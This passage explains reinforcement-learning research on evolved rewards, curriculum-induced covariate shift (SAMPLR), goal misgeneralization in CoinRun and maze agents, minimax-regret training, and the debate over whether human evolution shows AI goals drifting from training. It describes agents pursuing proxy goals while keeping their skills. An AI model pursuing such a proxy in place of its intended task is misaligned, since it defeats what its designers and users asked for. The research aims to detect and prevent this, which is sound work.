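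*REvolve* tests this more directly by training new agents on its evolved driving reward in two unfamiliar environments, one with a new landscape but similar traffic, and the other with the heavier traffic in which its agents lasted only a short time. The evolved reward beat Eureka's and the expert's in both. The researchers suspect that the agents did poorly in heavier traffic because the image-processing part of the network sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. If so, the problem was the agents' perception, and the reward still suited the new environment.

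A reward can match the true one throughout training and still be wrong elsewhere. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example from a small grid world, though its reward was learned by a neural network rather than evolved. The learned reward closely matched the true reward on steps from the training environment. The researchers suspected that it was responding to the wrong features, so they tested it on artificial steps they built by hand. When they added many goal squares, it returned a large negative number. In a new environment with an object that destroys the goal, it would have encouraged the agent to go to that object, which earns nothing under the true reward.

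Designers can check an evolved reward program in the same way. This takes almost no computation, because they don't have to train an agent, but somebody has to think of a revealing case.

### When the curriculum changes how common things are

A curriculum deliberately trains the agent on a different mix of levels from the one it will meet in use. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this mismatch *curriculum-induced covariate shift* and work out when it does harm. Their example is a self-driving car on roads where ice is rare and hard to see. A curriculum that favours difficult levels may give the car so much practice on ice that it drives slowly in good weather too.

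The shift matters only if the agent can't tell which situation it is in. Let τ be everything the agent has observed so far and θ a hidden condition, such as whether there is ice ahead. The return that a policy π can expect from then on is proportional to

Σ P(θ) · P(τ | θ) · V(π | τ, θ)

where the sum runs over the possible conditions. P(θ) is how often a condition occurs, P(τ | θ) is how likely it makes the agent's observations, and V is the expected return under it. If the observations fit only one condition, only one term remains, and changing P(θ) doesn't change which policy is best. For the same reason, a curriculum over goals causes no such problem if the agent can observe its goal.

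Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the harm with an agent that has to pass through up to eight rooms, kicking open the locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent can't see which. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. If the apple is correct 70% of the time, always choosing it earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. The banana is the better choice unless the apple is correct more than 77% of the time. If a curriculum made the apple correct 90% of the time during training, the agent would learn to choose the apple, and would then earn 2.1 instead of 3 in the real setting, where the apple is correct 70% of the time.

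Ordinary replay, which favours levels with high estimated regret, did worst on this task. It kept changing which fruit was usually correct, because that kept the agent's regret high. Agents trained on random levels saw the right mix of fruit but struggled to get through the rooms, and levelled off at a return of about 1. The remedy was to let the curriculum choose the rooms while the system chose which fruit was correct according to the real frequencies. Agents trained this way got through more rooms and learned to choose the banana.

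This remedy is less suitable for ice, because a car that meets ice only at its real frequency gets little practice on it. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, which lets the curriculum choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them:

1. The agent drives on a track that the curriculum has chosen, which may have an unusual amount of ice.
2. At every step, a second simulator copies the exact physical state of the car. It then redraws the ice at random, using the real frequencies and what the agent has observed so far.
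3. The second simulator carries out the agent's action, and the agent learns from the result.
4. The drive continues on the original track.

The agent can therefore encounter unusual situations more often, but what it learns about braking in them reflects how likely ice really is. Jiang and colleagues proved that if training reaches an approximate equilibrium, the resulting policy is nearly optimal for the real frequencies on every level, including rare ones.

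They tested the method on car racing with invisible ice, where about 6% of the track is icy on average in the real mix. These are the average returns over ten runs on unfamiliar Formula 1 tracks:

| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Ordinary replay | Replay, ice at real frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
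| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Both corrections scored higher than ordinary replay in the real mix, and SAMPLR was clearly best when there was much more ice than usual. Ordinary replay scored lowest throughout, although in the real mix the difference between it and random levels could be due to chance.

This shift was the opposite of the one in the self-driving example. Replay gave agents less ice than random levels did, probably because clear tracks offer higher returns and so allow higher regret. A designer therefore can't assume that a curriculum of hard levels will at least make an agent cautious.

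SAMPLR needs a simulator that it can reset to an exact state, and it needs the real frequencies or an estimate of them. It also assumes that every condition the agent will meet can occur in training.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent trained with a correct reward keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended task. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this failure experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

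Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. During training, "go right" and "get the coin" had required the same behaviour, so an agent pursuing either goal would have earned the same reward.

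An evolutionary search that scored agents on the same levels would also have given this agent the maximum score. The researchers greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Varying the levels in other ways wouldn't have helped, since the layouts and obstacles already differed between levels.

Langosco and colleagues found other proxies in mazes. Agents trained with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, agents kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This isn't obviously a mistake, because training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered.

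In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give feedback more often. They compare this with the finding that limited agents can do better with a reward other than the task's own score. The same features that make an evolved reward easy to learn from may therefore also lead an agent to learn a proxy even when its reward is correct.

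### Levels on which two goals differ

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an adversary could find the revealing levels automatically. In its main example, a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

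They divide levels according to whether the proxy can lead the agent astray:

- On a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is one example.
- On a *C-distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C. A maze with reachable cheese away from the corner is usually of this kind, for some value of C.

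A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. V(π; Λ) is the average true return of policy π on a mix of levels Λ, with returns between 0 and 1. G(π; Λ) is its average regret on that mix.

Training rarely finds the best policy exactly, so Abdel Sadek's group consider every policy within a tolerance ε of the best. Their result about training on a fixed mix of levels is:

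```
if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π such that
    V(π; Train)  ≥  best V on Train  − ε
    V(π; Deploy) <  best V on Deploy − βC
and π is best for the proxy in deployment
```

A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

If the training instead minimises regret against an adversary that can choose any mix of levels, the result is:

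```
if   worst-case G of π  ≤  lowest possible worst-case G + ε
then V(π; Deploy)  ≥  best V on Deploy − ε
```

Here the policy can observe which level it is on, so a single policy can be optimal on every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy that meets the condition therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the mix in deployment.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and 0.5% of the training levels are distinguishing. In deployment 90% are, and a mouse that follows the proxy loses more than 0.8 on each of them:

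| Mix of levels | Distinguishing levels | Average loss from following the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5% | at most 0.005 |
| Deployment | 90% | more than 0.72 |
| Chosen by the adversary | 100% | more than 0.8 |

The proxy-seeking mouse passes as near-optimal in ordinary training because its loss of 0.005 is below the tolerance, but it fails in training against the adversary, where it loses more than 0.8. Any policy that passes training against the adversary loses at most 0.01 in deployment, whatever the share of distinguishing levels.

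The result for ordinary training shows only that a proxy-seeking policy can pass it. A learning algorithm might still find a better policy. The guarantee for minimax regret weakens when training falls short of the ideal. If the adversary gets only within 0.02 of the highest regret it could cause, the bound on the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.03.

Hidden information weakens the guarantee further. The T-shaped maze has an unavoidable regret of 1, which would raise the bound for ordinary mazes to 1.01. That bound is useless because an agent can earn at most 0.9 in those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest the same staged remedy for this regret stagnation as Beukman and colleagues.

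### Can the adversary find the rare levels?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested random levels, replay and ACCEL, which evolves new levels by editing old ones, in three small maze games. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The test levels were almost all distinguishing. Random levels needed a fairly large share to prevent goal misgeneralization:

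| Game | Proxy goal | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | gather keys | about 10% |

The agents that failed were still competent. They did well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use.

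In the corner game, both replay and ACCEL worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some versions worked with fewer. Once an agent ignores cheese away from the corner, its regret on those levels is high, so the adversary selects them more often. In the dish game, training on random levels for longer helped a little. But when distinguishing levels were very rare, agents trained on random levels for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million. Regret-based training took about twice as long per training step because it also had to test levels.

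The results depended heavily on how the method estimated regret. One version calculated the best possible return on each level exactly, which is feasible in small mazes. With this version, ACCEL worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. The other version, like MaxMC, used the highest return achieved on the level so far. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random levels in the game with keys and chests. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance, and the method underestimates regret. This error was probably more damaging because ACCEL multiplies the levels it favours.

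Both methods also became less reliable as distinguishing levels became rarer, and replay with estimated regret was the least robust combination. Replay can't select a level that the generator never produces. In the main experiments, ACCEL couldn't turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones either, because its edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but not the cheese. When the researchers added an edit that moved the cheese to a random place, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original training levels included no distinguishing ones. Whether evolution finds such levels therefore depends on whether its designers let it edit the relevant feature.

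Even after successful training, some agents failed to collect the cheese from certain squares when the researchers kept one maze fixed and moved the cheese to each of 122 squares in turn. Results also depended on how the game encoded information. The dish game encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, to make the proxy more attractive. When both appeared once, even random levels worked fairly well with a small share of distinguishing levels.

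An adversary that minimises the agent's return again preferred impossible levels. In the corner game, they usually made up about 80% of its store.

### What if the reward itself evolved?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the protection from minimax regret depends on designers being able to train the agent on distinguishing levels once the method has identified them, and on the reward reliably favouring the true goal on those levels. They point out that a reward is often wrong in such unusual cases.

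An evolved reward may break this second assumption. For example, a search that scores rewards only in mazes with the cheese in the corner could select a reward that gives 1 for reaching the corner, since agents trained on it would collect all the cheese. If an adversary then used this reward to calculate regret in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it would find no regret for a mouse that goes to the corner and high regret for one that goes to the cheese. The adversary would therefore keep choosing levels that train the mouse to ignore the cheese, and better regret estimates would make it more effective at this.

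The adversary could instead calculate regret from the outer score. It would find mazes where the mouse misses the cheese, but practising in them would not help a mouse that still learns from the corner reward. The search would also have to use these mazes when it selects rewards, much as GERS uses its validation environments. This works only if the outer score is reliable in those mazes. If the cleaning robot's outer score comes from a camera that can't see under rugs, letting an adversary choose the levels would not make that score more reliable.

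Potential-based bonuses avoid the problem if designers add them to a reward that is correct in every level. The bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount, so they leave regret unchanged.

If designers can't train on any distinguishing levels before deployment, they need another approach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and, at a cost, ask an expert what to do.

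### Did human drives come apart from fitness?

People who worry about these failures often cite human evolution as a precedent. The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection favoured traits that increased *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly how well individuals pass on their genes through their own offspring and by helping relatives.
2. It gave people drives such as hunger, sexual desire and love, and no overriding wish to maximise the number of their descendants.
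3. In ancestral environments, acting on these drives usually led to surviving offspring.
4. In modern environments, the same drives lead to fewer offspring, partly because of contraception.

Selecting strongly for one result doesn't guarantee a mind that pursues this result when conditions change. Langosco and colleagues use people's concern with food and love as an example of proxy goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in his essay *AGI Ruin* that contraception and other technologies arrived in a burst too fast for natural selection to respond.

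If we describe human evolution as a two-loop search, fitness is the outer score, the drives are the evolved reward, and learning during a person's life is the inner loop. A couple who use contraception may be getting exactly what their drives reward, so their case is closer to the robot with the overfitted reward than to the CoinRun agent, which failed to pursue a correct reward.

Critics deny that evolution had a goal from which people could depart. In their view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured trait keeps changing. Peppered moths in England were mostly light until factory soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, and light moths became common again when the air got cleaner. If a breeder who likes light moths makes a gene for lightness more common, the gene has high fitness, but the breeder selected for colour rather than fitness. Selection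 can even lower a population's average fitness. When some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, trees take over, but they then shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

Defenders reply that selection favoured whichever colour helped the moths survive and reproduce, so reproduction describes what it favoured better than any one colour does. They also compare evolution to training agents against each other in the board game Go, where a tactic may win at first but stop working once opponents learn to defend against it. Critics answer that the reward in Go is always for winning, whereas natural selection may favour a costly trait at one time and its absence at another. For example, bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote can take over a population, but once all their rivals are immune, those that stop making the toxin do better.

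Another objection is that people still reproduce successfully and still have the goals that evolution gave them, including a desire for children. The human population has passed eight billion, and in one 2022 survey only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children. People also limited family size long before modern contraception. In the 1980s, Bugos and McCarthy found that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, had ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children could work, tended to have larger families than foragers. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that growing wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers, which would make small families an old response to circumstances.

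Defenders agree that the drives are old and argue that these unchanged drives now have different consequences. They point to birth rates, which are below replacement level in many countries. Critics reply that this period has been short and that most people still want children. A population can be large while its birth rate is low, so the two sides are partly relying on different measures of success.

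Critics also argue that AI training differs from evolution because designers can keep the selection criterion fixed. They compare training a system to recognise pictures with selecting people to care for their offspring, a trait that has lasted. But the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right even though its reward stayed fixed at 10 points for the coin throughout training.

Some of the disagreement is about the strength of the claim. The weaker claim is that a drive produced by selection keeps operating even when it no longer has the effects it was selected for. Some critics accept this but reject the stronger claim that evolution gives reason to expect an AI system's behaviour to depart from its training goal beyond recognition. The maze and CoinRun experiments support the weaker claim without relying on biology, but they can't show how far a different system would depart from its goal.

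The comparison also leaves out designers' ability to test an evolved reward in situations that no agent has met yet, provided they think of those situations or give the search a way to generate them. Natural selection could not test human drives against contraception before contraception existed.
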